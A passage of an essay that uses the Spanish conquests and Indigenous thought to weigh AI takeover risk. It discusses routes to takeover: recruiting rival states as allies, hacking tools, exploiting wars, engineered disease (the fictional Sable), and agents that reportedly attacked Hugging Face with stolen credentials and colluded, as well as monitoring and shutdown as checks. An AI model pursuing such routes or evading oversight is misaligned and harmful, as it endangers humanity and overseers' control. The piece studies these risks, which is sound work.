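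These writers describe who gains and loses from AI now. They could be right without settling whether an AI could take over, and a takeover would be possible even if every data worker earned a good wage. The two concerns are also compatible. The East India Company extracted wealth from Bengal, yet its directors could not control Clive. An AI company could likewise take data, minerals and labour as an empire does, then lose control of the AI it built with them.

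*Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), an essay by four Indigenous writers, Lewis, Arista and colleagues, includes a fear that lies between these two pictures. In it, the Plains Cree artist Archer Pechawis writes that he is "not worried about rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet", referring to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He fears hyper-intelligences that work for governments and corporations and carry out economic and military plans based on the same values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. In terms of the contact analogy, these AIs would be more like diligent colonial officials than conquistadors.

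Pechawis's worry would remain even if researchers solved the problem that worries Kokotajlo. Making AIs always obey their owners could prevent a takeover, but the AIs could still harm people on their owners' orders, which is how colonial officials did most of their damage.

### Servants, strangers and kin

Lewis and colleagues propose that people treat AIs as kin, rather than as masters or servants, within a circle of relationships that in many Indigenous traditions already includes animals, rocks and rivers. They draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, and they stress that there is no single Indigenous view and that they do not speak for their communities.

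Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, objects that people now imagine AI as a tool or slave that increases the wealth and *mana* (power or prestige) of its developers. She suggests that people relate to it as Hawaiians relate to the land, which feeds them and which they must look after. The Lakota artist Suzanne Kite describes a ceremony for making relatives, whose participants must provide feasts and give generously. She thinks that relations with an AI must also extend to the mines that supply its materials. If so, a company could not treat its AI as a relative and ignore the miners.

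In early 2018, Pechawis asked his dinner guests about accepting AI as kin. Most of them were Native, and most opposed the idea, some vehemently. One wrote to him afterwards that "AI has been advanced already as exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a keeper of Cree language and knowledge, was more open, and immediately worked out how he would address an AI that was his younger sibling or his older sister. He said he would accept one as kin, "but with a proviso", and pointed out that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

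Kinship is a better guide to how people should treat AIs than to how AIs would treat people. In all of these traditions both sides have obligations, and an AI might not meet its own. Tlaxcala's council claimed to have received Cortés in friendship and given him everything he needed, and its successors spent generations trying to get something in return. Pechawis partly answers this difficulty by suggesting that people shape the AIs. He wants Indigenous developers to build AI on Indigenous values, and he hopes that curious AIs would learn Indigenous languages. He concedes that Indigenous people make up only about 5 per cent of the population in Canada and 2 per cent in the United States, so they could build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI. The people who train AIs do have some influence over what those systems become, which the Tlaxcalans did not have over Cortés's upbringing.

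Some writers on AI cast the AIs themselves as the colonised. Companies own their AIs, put them to work without pay, alter their minds and switch them off, and much of the public discussion describes them as dangerous aliens. On this view, the fear of AI resembles the fear of strangers that people have often used to excuse mistreating them. Lewis and colleagues come close to this view when they write that Indigenous people "know what it is like to be declared non-human". They warn that treating human-like beings as slaves degrades every human relationship it touches, including the master's own.

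The objection is serious if AIs have experiences that matter morally, which nobody has established. Either way, it does not make AIs less dangerous. In 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, rose up, and within thirteen years they had driven out the French. Their revolt was justified, and the planters had been right to expect it. Comparing AIs to enslaved people rather than conquistadors does change the range of responses to the danger. A planter who feared a revolt could hire more guards or free the people he held, but someone who thinks only of conquistadors will consider only defences like the guards.

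### The quarrel over extraterrestrials

Scientists who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have faced similar criticism. The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that if alien civilisations existed, they would have colonised the galaxy by now, "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". Wright and Oman-Reagan point out that Hart's "we" includes the colonisers but not the people they colonised. Since Hart called himself a white separatist, they doubt this was an accident. They recommend that scientists stop using the word "colony" for settlements in space.

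Writers who apply the European-contact analogy to AI use "we" in the opposite way, putting all of humanity in the position of the Aztecs. This is better than Hart's usage, but it can suggest that living under a stronger power would be new to everyone, even though many people's families have already experienced it.

In 2018 Breakthrough Listen, a large project that searches for signals from other civilisations, invited several groups of scholars to comment on its work. Shorter and TallBear write in *Introduction to Settler Science and the Ethics of Contact* that theirs was one of five groups and the only one to represent Indigenous studies. Undark's *Decolonizing the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* (2022) links the group's concerns to wider criticism of space rhetoric such as "Manifest Destiny", a phrase a journalist coined in 1845 to argue for American expansion across the continent.

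The group's reply appears in full in *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement* (2021), by Atalay, Lempert and colleagues. The group's four members objected to the idea of "advanced civilizations" meeting less advanced ones, an idea they traced to colonial violence. They argued that a society that excels at sending signals across space need not be ahead in anything else. They called the project's intention to make contact immoral as it stood, and asked for a statement of ethics recognising that all life has a right to refuse contact and that whoever seeks contact must protect those contacted from harm. When they published the reply three years later, they wrote that the project's participants had never meaningfully engaged with their individual comments.

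Their point about excellence bears on the idea of superintelligence. If abilities do not come as a package, AIs may be superhuman at some things and poor at others for a long time. This offers limited comfort, because a conqueror does not need to be ahead at everything. In Mexico, the Spaniards were worse than their enemies at finding food and navigating, and local people helped them with both.

One member of the group, the anthropologist William Lempert, also criticised the stories. He wrote that nearly all Western science fiction about aliens assumes that they will kill us or that we should kill them, and that this projects a colonial disposition onto other beings. Hawking had used human history to guess how intelligent aliens might behave. Lempert objected that Hawking was relying on how some humans, at some times, had treated others. The objection weakens any claim that intelligent beings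 naturally conquer others, but it does not affect the existence proof.

Good intentions do not guarantee a harmless outcome either. James Cook's expedition sailed to Tahiti for a serious scientific purpose, to watch Venus pass in front of the sun in 1769. Soon afterwards it landed in New Zealand and Australia, and Lempert dates centuries of violent dispossession from those landings. An AI laboratory that only wants to cure diseases could similarly cause harm it did not intend.

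David Shorter, another member, suggested thinking of contact as a long phase instead of a single event. In many places, he wrote, people watched and listened to strangers for some time before they met. A long phase fits AI better than a landing does, since people have used increasingly capable systems for years and can still change how they build them. The right to refuse also applies to AI. Most people have had no say in whether companies should try to build a superintelligence, although its makers would expose everyone to the result. The Mexica could refuse the Spaniards only by fighting them, but people who do not want a superintelligence can still ask their governments to ban it.

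## What won the conquests, and whether an AI would have it

The Mexica held Tenochtitlan for nearly three months in 1521 before the city fell, and people who use the conquest in arguments about AI disagree about why they lost. Kokotajlo attributes the Spanish victory mainly to weapons and skill, some of his critics attribute it to smallpox, and many historians would put the Spaniards' Indigenous allies first. The answer matters to arguments about AI takeover because an AI would need its own equivalent of whatever won the conquest for the Spaniards.

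### Weapons and horses

The Mexica fought with wooden clubs and spears edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass that cuts as well as steel but shatters against it. One military historian puts the weapons of the Americas thousands of years behind those of Eurasia's farming societies. Several readers told Kokotajlo that he had made the gap sound too small, and he replied that he meant the gap as it looked on paper.

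After reading more about the war, Kokotajlo ranked horses first among the Spaniards' advantages, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns. Cavalry can scatter foot soldiers unless the soldiers stand close together behind long pikes, and European armies had taken centuries to learn to fight this way. The Mexica adapted quickly in other ways, losing several battles as they learned, but they never quite mastered the pike. Kokotajlo thinks mastering it was probably the best chance they missed. In Peru, Inca armies did better against horsemen once they were used to them.

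Cortés's thirteen boats may have mattered even more than the horses. Tenochtitlan stood on an island, and a shipwright in his company built the small fleet, which could overwhelm the city's canoes and cut off its food. Tlaxcalan porters carried the timber over the mountains. Pizarro had no use for boats in the Andes and little for cannon. One reader thought Kokotajlo had also underrated ships in Albuquerque's case. The monsoon winds reverse direction every half year, so merchants in the Indian Ocean sailed in predictable yearly circuits, and a few warships in the right harbour could catch a great deal of trade.

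By Kokotajlo's count, Cortés won seven battles against forces five to fifty times larger than his own before he first reached Tenochtitlan. The figures come from conquistadors, who had reason to exaggerate. The Spaniards' weapons kept them alive long enough to negotiate, but even taking the figures at face value, Kokotajlo concluded that any large city-state could have destroyed the expedition by attacking for several days.

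Better drones designed by an AI would usually have to be built in factories, where workers would see the designs. The Mexica could not breed horses or learn to make steel in two years, but a modern army can often copy a weapon it has captured. Tools for breaking into computers fit the comparison with the conquests better, because they need no factory and the victims may not understand what happened.

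### Practice

Pizarro met Cortés in Spain before sailing for Peru. The Incas, who had heard nothing about Mexico, let Pizarro's men march past their forts and came unarmed to meet him.

The case for Spanish skill is weaker in Mexico. Moctezuma's messengers reported on Cortés from the time he landed, and the Maya seem to have heard something of what the Spaniards had done in the Caribbean. Kokotajlo found the Aztecs' intelligence better than he had expected, and could not decide how unreasonable their choices were. The Spaniards also blundered badly. While Cortés was at the coast, the men he had left in the capital massacred nobles at a festival, setting off a revolt that nearly destroyed the whole Spanish force.

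The Aztecs and Incas were experienced conquerors themselves. Both had built their empires in about a century, using the same mixture of force and diplomacy as the Spaniards. But the Incas had no experience of an enemy who came from outside their world and did not feel bound by any of its customs.

Neither side in a conflict over AI would have lived through an AI takeover before. An AI would have an advantage over Pizarro, who had to cross an ocean to ask for advice, because what one copy of a system learns can pass to all the others. People can test a system thousands of times before they rely on it, which the Incas could not do with the Spaniards. The Spaniards practised on the Canary Islands and in the Caribbean, where failure did them little harm, but an AI that rehearsed on small targets would risk being discovered.

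### Smallpox

Soon after Kokotajlo's essay appeared, Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued that it missed the main cause of the conquests. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases from Eurasia. Barnett understood historians to agree that these diseases had destroyed the Aztec and Inca societies, and that weapons and strategy had relatively little to do with it. He used Africa as a test, writing that many societies there had technology no better than the Incas', yet Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century. Disease there hindered the invaders until quinine gave them some protection from malaria.

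Kokotajlo answered that the African case supported his view. If healthy Europeans had invaded and lost, that would have been evidence that their weapons and skill were not enough, but disease prevented a fair test. He added that Albuquerque had won without help from disease. Barnett thought Albuquerque's case was too different to be strong evidence, because Albuquerque had mostly taken trading ports and successful campaigns are common in history.

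The rest of the dispute was about arithmetic. Kokotajlo had claimed that a force with a slight edge can take a region 10,000 times its size. If an epidemic killed 90 per cent of the region's people and their power fell in proportion, the mismatch would still be 1,000 to 1, and winning at those odds would still be astonishing.

Barnett thought that a society that has lost nine in ten of its people hardly exists any more. Its commanders are dead, its fields lie untended, many survivors are disabled, and people who know nothing about germs blame one another. Another participant suggested that, on this view, power might fall by 99.9 per cent, and both Barnett and Kokotajlo accepted this as a fair account of their disagreement. That would leave a thousandth of the region's power, and odds of 10 to 1 against the Spaniards. Kokotajlo had said he would expect the Spaniards, with their equipment,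 to beat a force about ten times their size, so at those odds their victory would need no special explanation.

If a tenth of the people have a thousandth of the power, each survivor has a hundredth of the power he had before. The way the survivors fought makes this hard to believe. The Mexica defended their city for months after the epidemic, and in one counterattack they captured more than fifty Spaniards alive. In Peru, about a decade after the first epidemic, Manco Inca raised an army large enough to besiege Cuzco for months.

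The figure of 90 per cent is also too high for the time of the conquests, because it is an estimate of the total loss from many epidemics over several generations. Kokotajlo later put the first wave at about half, and Barnett himself cited 40 per cent for the Aztecs. With half the people dead and power falling in proportion, the mismatch is 5,000 to 1. The original 10,000 to 1 also overstates the mismatch in Kokotajlo's favour, because it compares soldiers with whole populations, including children. In the final battle, the defenders had between 80 and 300 warriors for each Spaniard, not counting the Spaniards' allies.

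Timing matters more than any of these ratios. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, entered the city and fled from it again, so it cannot explain how he got that far. But it came when he had few men left, many of them wounded, and it killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, within months of his taking office. It also killed one of Tlaxcala's leading lords. Cortés wrote to the king that an allied city had asked him to choose successors for lords who had died of the disease. The Spaniards could settle such successions because they were not dying themselves.

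In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s, and a civil war between two of his other sons followed. Historians still debate whether the disease was smallpox. Kokotajlo replied that the worst of the epidemic had passed by the time Pizarro came, and that civil wars often start without a plague. Barnett objected that this reduced the lesson to the unsurprising claim that well-organised groups can conquer societies already in chaos. Kokotajlo thought the lesson was still worth knowing, since wars and revolts are common. An AI that could wait for a war or revolt would not have to cause one.

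Kokotajlo also compared the conquests with the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of the people in much of Europe. As far as he knew, no wandering band of a thousand men took over a European kingdom, which suggests that plague alone does not let a small force win. The comparison is imperfect, because no immune outsiders arrived in Europe during the plague. The Ottomans gained their first lasting foothold in Europe in 1354, in a Byzantine Empire that had just suffered both plague and a civil war, which they had entered as allies of one side. They did not take Constantinople for another century.

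Barnett's lesson for AI was to study whether an AI could create pandemics. The comparison fits in one way, since an AI could not catch a human disease. But as long as an AI needed people to run its power stations, a pandemic that killed them would endanger it too. Spanish settlers had a similar problem, because they depended on the labour and tribute of the people who were dying.

### Kokotajlo's predictions

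Kokotajlo had written his essay after reading Wikipedia. In response to Barnett and others, he added a caveat that his conclusions held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He then set out to read William Prescott's histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, published in the 1840s. Before he got far, he wrote down what he expected to find and how confident he was, to make it harder to persuade himself afterwards that he had been right.

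| Prediction | Confidence | Kokotajlo's verdict after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox killed at least a tenth as many of Cortés's allies as of his enemies | 80% | Yes |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes |
| Some evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Between unclear and no |
| Cortés knew much more than the Aztecs about earlier contacts | 90% | Probably, but by less than expected |
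| The Aztecs understood Spanish tactics and weapons less well than the reverse | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
| In Peru, disease mattered mainly by reducing troops and starting the civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro's strategy drew on Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes |

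Few people who argue from history test their predictions this way. One reader, though pleased with the exercise, pointed out that the predictions were vague, and Kokotajlo judged them himself. The prediction about Cortés's chances was also easy to meet, since it would count as correct even if Cortés would have lost eight times out of ten without smallpox. After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo thought Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox was definitely above 10 per cent and possibly above 50.

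Kokotajlo later wrote that he had read three very long histories, which he did not name there, and was withdrawing the caveat. Prescott does support his view that the Spaniards had got far before the epidemic and that it ravaged their allies as well. But Prescott relied heavily on Spanish accounts, and, as Barnett had mentioned, historians took little interest in disease as a cause of the collapse until the 1960s. A book from the 1840s was therefore unlikely to show him that he had underrated smallpox.

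Prescott also accepted that Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor, Moctezuma, for months before smallpox arrived, and Kokotajlo's verdict on Cortés's chances relies on this. In a later book on the meeting of Cortés and Moctezuma, Restall argues that Moctezuma never surrendered and that the story of his surrender served to justify the war. If Restall is right, Cortés had survived as a guest in a city he did not control, and had not already won once without the help of disease. The evidence then supports the claim that the Spaniards could become dangerous without smallpox, but leaves open whether they could have won without it, so Kokotajlo had good reason to keep the caveat.

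### Whose war it was

About 1,000 Spaniards fought in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, beside 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies. The Spaniards were therefore between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent of their own side.

The Spaniards' weapons and horses made each of them worth more than one warrior, so it is fairer to count fighting strength. If a Spaniard was worth five warriors, the low end of the odds at which Cortés had won his early battles, the Spaniards supplied between 2 and 6 per cent of the coalition's strength. If he was worth fifty, the high end, they supplied between 20 and 38 per cent, and Indigenous soldiers still did most of the fighting. The real figure was probably well below this high estimate, because local troops had fought beside the Spaniards in some of those early battles.

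Restall calls the search for native allies a standard procedure of Spanish conquest. Cortés had already brought 200 Indigenous Cubans to Mexico. In 1524 Pedro de Alvarado took thousands of Nahua warriors from central Mexico into highland Guatemala, expecting to find another rivalry like the one between Tenochtitlan and Tlaxcala. He found one between two Maya peoples, the Cakchiquel and the Quiche, and a brutal civil war followed. At the start of Manco Inca's siege of Cuzco, the Spaniards had fewer than 1,000 Andean allies. The number grew to more than 4,000 when two of Manco's brothers changed sides, and Restall thinks Pizarro's forces there would probably have perished without these allies.

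The war in Mexico was in large part a continuation of old quarrels. Even Texcoco, one of the three cities that had founded the Aztec empire, joined Cortés during a dispute over its throne. Spanish aid still made a difference, since Cortés's ally Tlaxcala had never beaten Tenochtitlan alone. Both the Spaniards and their allies were probably necessary, so it is pointless to divide the credit by percentage. In 1521, a Tlaxcalan could reasonably have called it Tlaxcala's victory. In his essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo calls the conquistadors "successful" only in the sense that they achieved their goals, and by that standard their allies had succeeded too.

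The Spaniards ended up in control partly because they were probably easier for the allies to unite around than any local power, since no city in Mexico had spent generations fighting them. They could also replace their losses from overseas, while every epidemic left fewer people to oppose them. Barnett's case is most persuasive here. Smallpox may have mattered less in taking Tenochtitlan than in ensuring that the Spaniards kept what their allies had helped them win.

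One critic told Kokotajlo that the Spaniards had not really conquered Mexico by the 1520s, because most people there did not come under their direct control until much later. Kokotajlo replied that the important date is when the conquered lose their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. This definition is sensible, but it makes the conquest harder to date. Cortés's allies could probably have expelled him in 1521 if they had agreed to, but they had no strong reason to, and more Spaniards arrived every year after that.

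Of the four explanations, local allies would be the easiest for an AI to obtain. Countries and companies already compete, and one that expects to lose to a rival has a motive to accept help from a system it does not fully trust. Kokotajlo thinks a company led by a clever AI could take over a region such as North Korea, Nigeria or the United Kingdom in this way. The AI could add computers much as the Spaniards added settlers, and its allies might not notice when they had lost their chance to remove it.

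An ally needs something to offer, and the Spaniards offered Tlaxcala steel and horses from across an ocean, which it could get from nobody else. But two rival governments could probably buy similar AI systems from competing companies. An AI would be in Cortés's position only if one side had it and the other had nothing comparable.

### The expeditions that failed

The successes Kokotajlo chose look less typical beside other expeditions from the same period. Juan Ponce de León died in 1521 after Indigenous warriors attacked his attempt to settle Florida. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men inland in Florida, and only four of them survived. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553 and kept most of their land for three more centuries.

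The Portuguese also lost battles. In 1510 Khoikhoi herders at Table Bay, in what is now Cape Town, killed Francisco de Almeida, Albuquerque's predecessor in India, and more than fifty of his men. Chinese fleets drove off Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522. In Africa and Asia, the Portuguese mostly held coastal forts, often because local rulers found them useful. Some historians think Europeans had no military superiority outside the Americas in this period.

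Hernando de Soto's expedition is the most useful of the failures because it had nearly everything that Kokotajlo thinks won the conquests. Soto had served under Pizarro at Atahualpa's capture and grown rich on the ransom. He landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men and over 200 horses, and marched through populous chiefdoms in what is now the southeastern United States. He seized chiefs as Pizarro had seized the emperor, which got him food and porters. But he never found a ruler whose capture would give him control of a whole country, or a large people ready to help him overthrow such a ruler. He died by the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men got home.

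Soto's failure suggests that weapons and practice were not enough, and that the Spaniards also needed an empire with a centre to seize and subjects who resented it. The Aztec and Inca empires were both young and widely disliked. The Maya of Yucatán had many small rulers, and although the Spaniards found some allies there, they never controlled the whole peninsula. A conqueror could take over an empire by putting himself at the top, but where there was no empire he had to win each district separately.

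Kokotajlo guesses that one or two expeditions failed for every one that succeeded on a similar scale, a success rate between a third and a half. He finds it telling that the two greatest states in the Americas both fell to the first expedition that attacked them. That record is striking, but it consists of two cases, and Cortés needed a second attempt after he fled in 1520. Kokotajlo's rough guess would rule out pure luck as an explanation, but conquest could still have worked only in particular places.

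Japan's escape from conquest in the 1850s, which Kokotajlo raised himself, also suggests that capturing the ruler mattered, since the Americans never got near Japan's. Like the Maya cities and unlike the Inca empire, today's world has no single ruler to capture. But it is more exposed in another way, because governments, banks and power companies in many countries depend on the same few software suppliers.

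### Clever people and powerful ones

None of the four explanations relies on intelligence in the ordinary sense, since Cortés owed his advantages largely to what other Europeans had built and learned. Kokotajlo's colleague Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human power in general depends on others in the same way. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average modern American. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because his society has shared and stored its discoveries and lets large numbers of people work together.

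So an AI somewhat cleverer than a person should not be able to produce much better technology than everyone else. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. To do better, an AI would have to replace something on the scale of a society. Grace expects an AI of roughly human ability to sell its work instead, as people do, or its owners to sell it. Everybody could then buy the results, and the owners would get the money.

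An AI that learns from human writing differs from the Spanish in Mexico because it learns from knowledge its opponents also have. In 1519 Spain and the Aztecs had separate stocks of knowledge, and only Spain's included steelmaking. The AI's lead would have to come from later discoveries that it kept to itself, or from using shared knowledge faster.

She also doubts that cleverness beats other advantages, such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty. She notes that elephants do not rule gnats, that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. She answers the objection that humans are too alike in ability for such comparisons to mean much by pointing to chess, where the gap between the best and worst human players is about as large as the gap between an amateur and someone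 moving at random.

Grace published these doubts in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and she qualified them. She thought AIs would probably surpass people at absorbing information and at coordinating, and that it mattered how much thinking they did in total. In her view, AIs that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but AIs equivalent to a million human civilisations probably could. She considered the danger a reasonable concern but saw no case for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

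The usual reply is that a company can run thousands of copies of one AI, and that copies sharing their results begin to resemble a society rather than a single clever individual. The agents that attacked Hugging Face offer some support for this, since they shared what they found. They also used stolen credentials to get more access, which casts some doubt on her suggestion that people might keep AIs weak by granting them few rights and little access. But OpenAI could still switch off the model afterwards, and no ruler in Mexico had that power over the Spaniards.

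Kokotajlo's cases are also a partial answer. Cortés arrived with little money, no local standing and no allies, and he acquired all three within months. Grace imagines a future in which persuasive AIs fail to gain power mainly because everyone knows they are seeking it. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Spaniards and had some idea of what they could do, but joined them anyway because Tenochtitlan was already their enemy.

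## Whether the analogy makes the future look too bad or too good

The conquest of Mexico could make AI look less dangerous than it is, because Cortés needed allies to take Tenochtitlan and a superintelligence might not need any. In another respect, the conquest is too grim a precedent. The Mexica had almost no warning before Spanish ships appeared off their coast, whereas people have argued about superintelligence for decades and can examine AI systems as they build them.

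A difference between European contact and AI can therefore make the analogy too hopeful or too bleak, and the direction may differ between takeover and custody. On takeover, the analogy is too hopeful if an AI would win more easily than the conquistadors did, and too bleak if it would find winning harder or have less reason to try. On custody, it is too hopeful if people would live worse under an AI than colonised peoples lived under their rulers, or would not survive.

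### Differences that could make things worse

The gap in ability between AI and humans could be far larger than the one between the Spaniards and the Aztecs. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. But Grace points out that how much a gap in intelligence matters depends on the task. No machine can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and an AI probably could not forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

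Colonial governments depended on local soldiers, clerks, porters and farmers, who could desert or work slowly. An AI with enough machines would not need these workers. Grace notes that the usual argument that AI will lead to disaster would also apply to corporations, which are powerful and pursue goals of their own, yet few people expect them to end humanity. One explanation she considers is that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in.

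Colonisers breathed the same air as the people they ruled and ate food from the same soil, so although they ruined a great deal of land, they had to keep the country fit for human life. An AI would need electricity, cooling and machinery, which it might be able to run on a planet too hot or too poisonous for people. It could also use weapons that would have killed the colonisers along with their enemies.

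Many colonised people survived by moving into mountains, forests and swamps where governments found it too expensive to follow. An AI that could watch every road and read every message would leave few such places. Its machines would also obey orders to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers have sometimes refused. These powers would help an AI keep control more than they would help it gain control.

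### Differences that could make things better

An AI might feel no hatred, seek no status and have no use for gold. That would remove one reason to attack and much of the cruelty that followed the conquests, though instrumental convergence could still give it a reason to seize resources. Grace doubts that seizure would usually be worth the effort. She writes that taking over the universe would help her find romance, but that it is so difficult that the idea is laughable for almost any human goal. It would have to be enormously easier for an AI to become the obvious move.

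The Spaniards brought smallpox by accident. An AI could make a disease on purpose, but it would carry no such infection. This would help the defenders, though how much depends on how far disease decided the conquests, which Barnett and Kokotajlo disagree about. The difference is clearer for how people would fare under an AI's control, because epidemics probably caused most of the deaths in the Americas after contact.

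People can test an AI, limit its access and change it before it has any power. Kraus suggests having cheap, fast AI models search the memories, emails and other output of more capable systems for signs of malice. Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives an example of how such control can fail even when people formally have it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than nine in ten employees threatened to resign. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A company might find it just as hard to remove an AI it depended on.

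An AI might also gain more from trade than from seizure. In Thompson's bargaining model, this can be true even when the AI has no long-term stake in people, because they can withhold future output. Europeans and Native Americans traded furs and deerskins on a large scale, and wampum (shell beads) was for a time legal currency in Massachusetts. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a thread republished by his institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky answers that the land was sometimes worth more to Europeans than its inhabitants' labour.

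### Differences with effects in both directions

An AI without the cruelty of human conquerors may also lack their scruples. In 1542, after Las Casas and others had campaigned for it, the Spanish Crown forbade any further enslavement of Indigenous people. Settlers often evaded the law, but their victims could appeal to it. An AI with no feelings about people would have no reason to torture a captive for amusement, but none of its copies would object when it took the captive's food. The loss of scruples would matter little to people who had been kept alive because they were useful, but it would be fatal to those who had been kept alive out of mercy.

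An AI might have scruples. In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier points out that today's most capable systems learn from human writing and that their misbehaviour so far has had familiar motives. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because flattery keeps people talking. Grace argues that a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a system trained on photographs almost never does, so a system that learned values from many examples might not leave out kindness. Her comparison is better evidence that an AI would know what people value than that it would care about those things itself.

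An AI that cared about people in the wrong way could be worse than an indifferent one. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes Mink, a fictional chatbot from Yudkowsky and Soares's book whose makers trained it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and forces them to chat all day and say how much they enjoy it. In a slightly more complicated version, Mink prefers artificial chat partners and kills everyone, though it doesn't hate anybody in either version.

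A larger gap in ability would make an AI more likely to win, but the AI might kill fewer people in doing so. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of humanity because it would have more trouble ensuring victory without doing so. Near-total control might also reduce the killing, since an AI that could prevent any revolt would not need to kill people to be safe from them.

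An AI's physical needs could help people resist it at first, because it depends on power stations and chip factories, which people currently run. The inhabitants of Tenochtitlan stopped feeding the Spaniards in 1520, and engineers could similarly cut off an AI's electricity if they acted before it had another source.

In the table, "too hopeful" means the difference would make the AI case worse than the colonial one, and "too bleak" means it would make the AI case better.

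| Difference from the colonial cases | Analogy on takeover | Analogy on custody | What the entry assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far larger gap in ability | Too hopeful | Could be either | The tasks that decide a conflict leave room to surpass people. For custody, it also matters whether the AI uses its security to spare them |
| No need for human workers or collaborators | Too hopeful | Too hopeful | Machines can run mines, factories and power stations |
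| No need for the same air, food and climate | Too hopeful, except while people control the electricity | Too hopeful | The AI would gain something by damaging the Earth and gives people little or no weight |
| Control too complete for evasion or revolt | Little effect on the seizure, but too hopeful about reversing it | Mostly too hopeful | No rival or outside authority remains |
| No hatred, status-seeking or hunger for gold | Too bleak | Too bleak | The AI's goals need little from the world, and it does not want something worse from people |
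| No religious or moral scruples | Little effect | Too hopeful | Training on human writing does not produce them |
| No accidental epidemic | Too bleak | Too bleak | Disease did much of the damage, and the AI does not create one |
| People have warning and can shape the AI | Too bleak | Too bleak | People act on the warning, and training changes what the AI wants as well as how it behaves in tests |
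| Trade may pay better than seizure | Too bleak | Too bleak | People's work is worth more to the AI than the resources they use |

Counting the entries on each side isn't enough, because some of the assumptions conflict. If machines can run every mine, the AI has little to gain from human miners, so anyone who assumes this cannot rely much on trade. Timing matters too, because people can test an AI and cut off its electricity mainly before it has won, while its independence from them would grow afterwards. Colonial history is therefore more likely to give too hopeful a picture of custody than of takeover.

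### "Colonised peoples survived, so people would survive AI"

Millions of people still speak Nahuatl, Quechua or a Maya language five centuries after the conquests, but this does not show that humanity would survive an AI takeover, even in a diminished state.

The premise that colonised peoples survived is true of many but not all. Shanawdithit, the last known member of the Beothuk of Newfoundland, died in 1829. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a hundred peoples had a 90 per cent chance of surviving colonisation. About ninety would survive, and a historian could fairly write that colonised peoples had survived. In the comparison with AI, however, humanity is a single people that would face the 10 per cent chance of extinction once, and no other people would be left if it died out.

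"Survive" can also describe very different outcomes. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, rewires their minds so thoroughly that they become someone else. Colonial schools tried to remake children and did lasting harm, but they could not change them that completely.

Colonised peoples survived partly because their rulers wanted workers, taxpayers and allies. An AI might want human help too, but perhaps only for a while. In Yudkowsky and Soares's main story, as Alexander summarises it, an AI called Sable avoids releasing a plague that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to maintain its data centres. Instead it releases what seems to be a mild cold, which gives people an average of twelve kinds of cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, they give Sable more and more computing power and let AI do the work of the sick. Once Sable can run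 its data centres without people, it either kills them directly or expands its factories until their waste heat boils the oceans.

The rulers also needed a habitable country, which an AI would not. Keeping people alive would still use very little of its resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing their food would take much more. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so with Earth's own sunlight, so its wishes would matter far more than the size of the solar system.

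Some peoples also survived because rival powers kept one another in check. The Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) dealt with both France and Britain, and they lost much of their leverage once Britain had driven France out of the region by 1763. Kraus thinks that billions of capable AI agents might exist by the time a full superintelligence appears, and that they might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the agents to side with one another instead, because people would not know how to keep them loyal. Kraus replies that imperfect loyalty might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 cooperated readily, but nearly all ran on the same model, so they are a poor test of whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

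Finally, colonisers and colonised people had children together, often through coercion, and many people in Mexico and Peru descend from both. An AI would have no children or other relatives among the people it ruled.

The analogy gives little reason for optimism once AI no longer needs human workers, unless rival AIs protect people or the AI itself cares about them. Greenblatt and Christiano's reasons for expecting an AI to care a little have almost nothing to do with colonial history.

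### "Contact was catastrophic, so AI would be"

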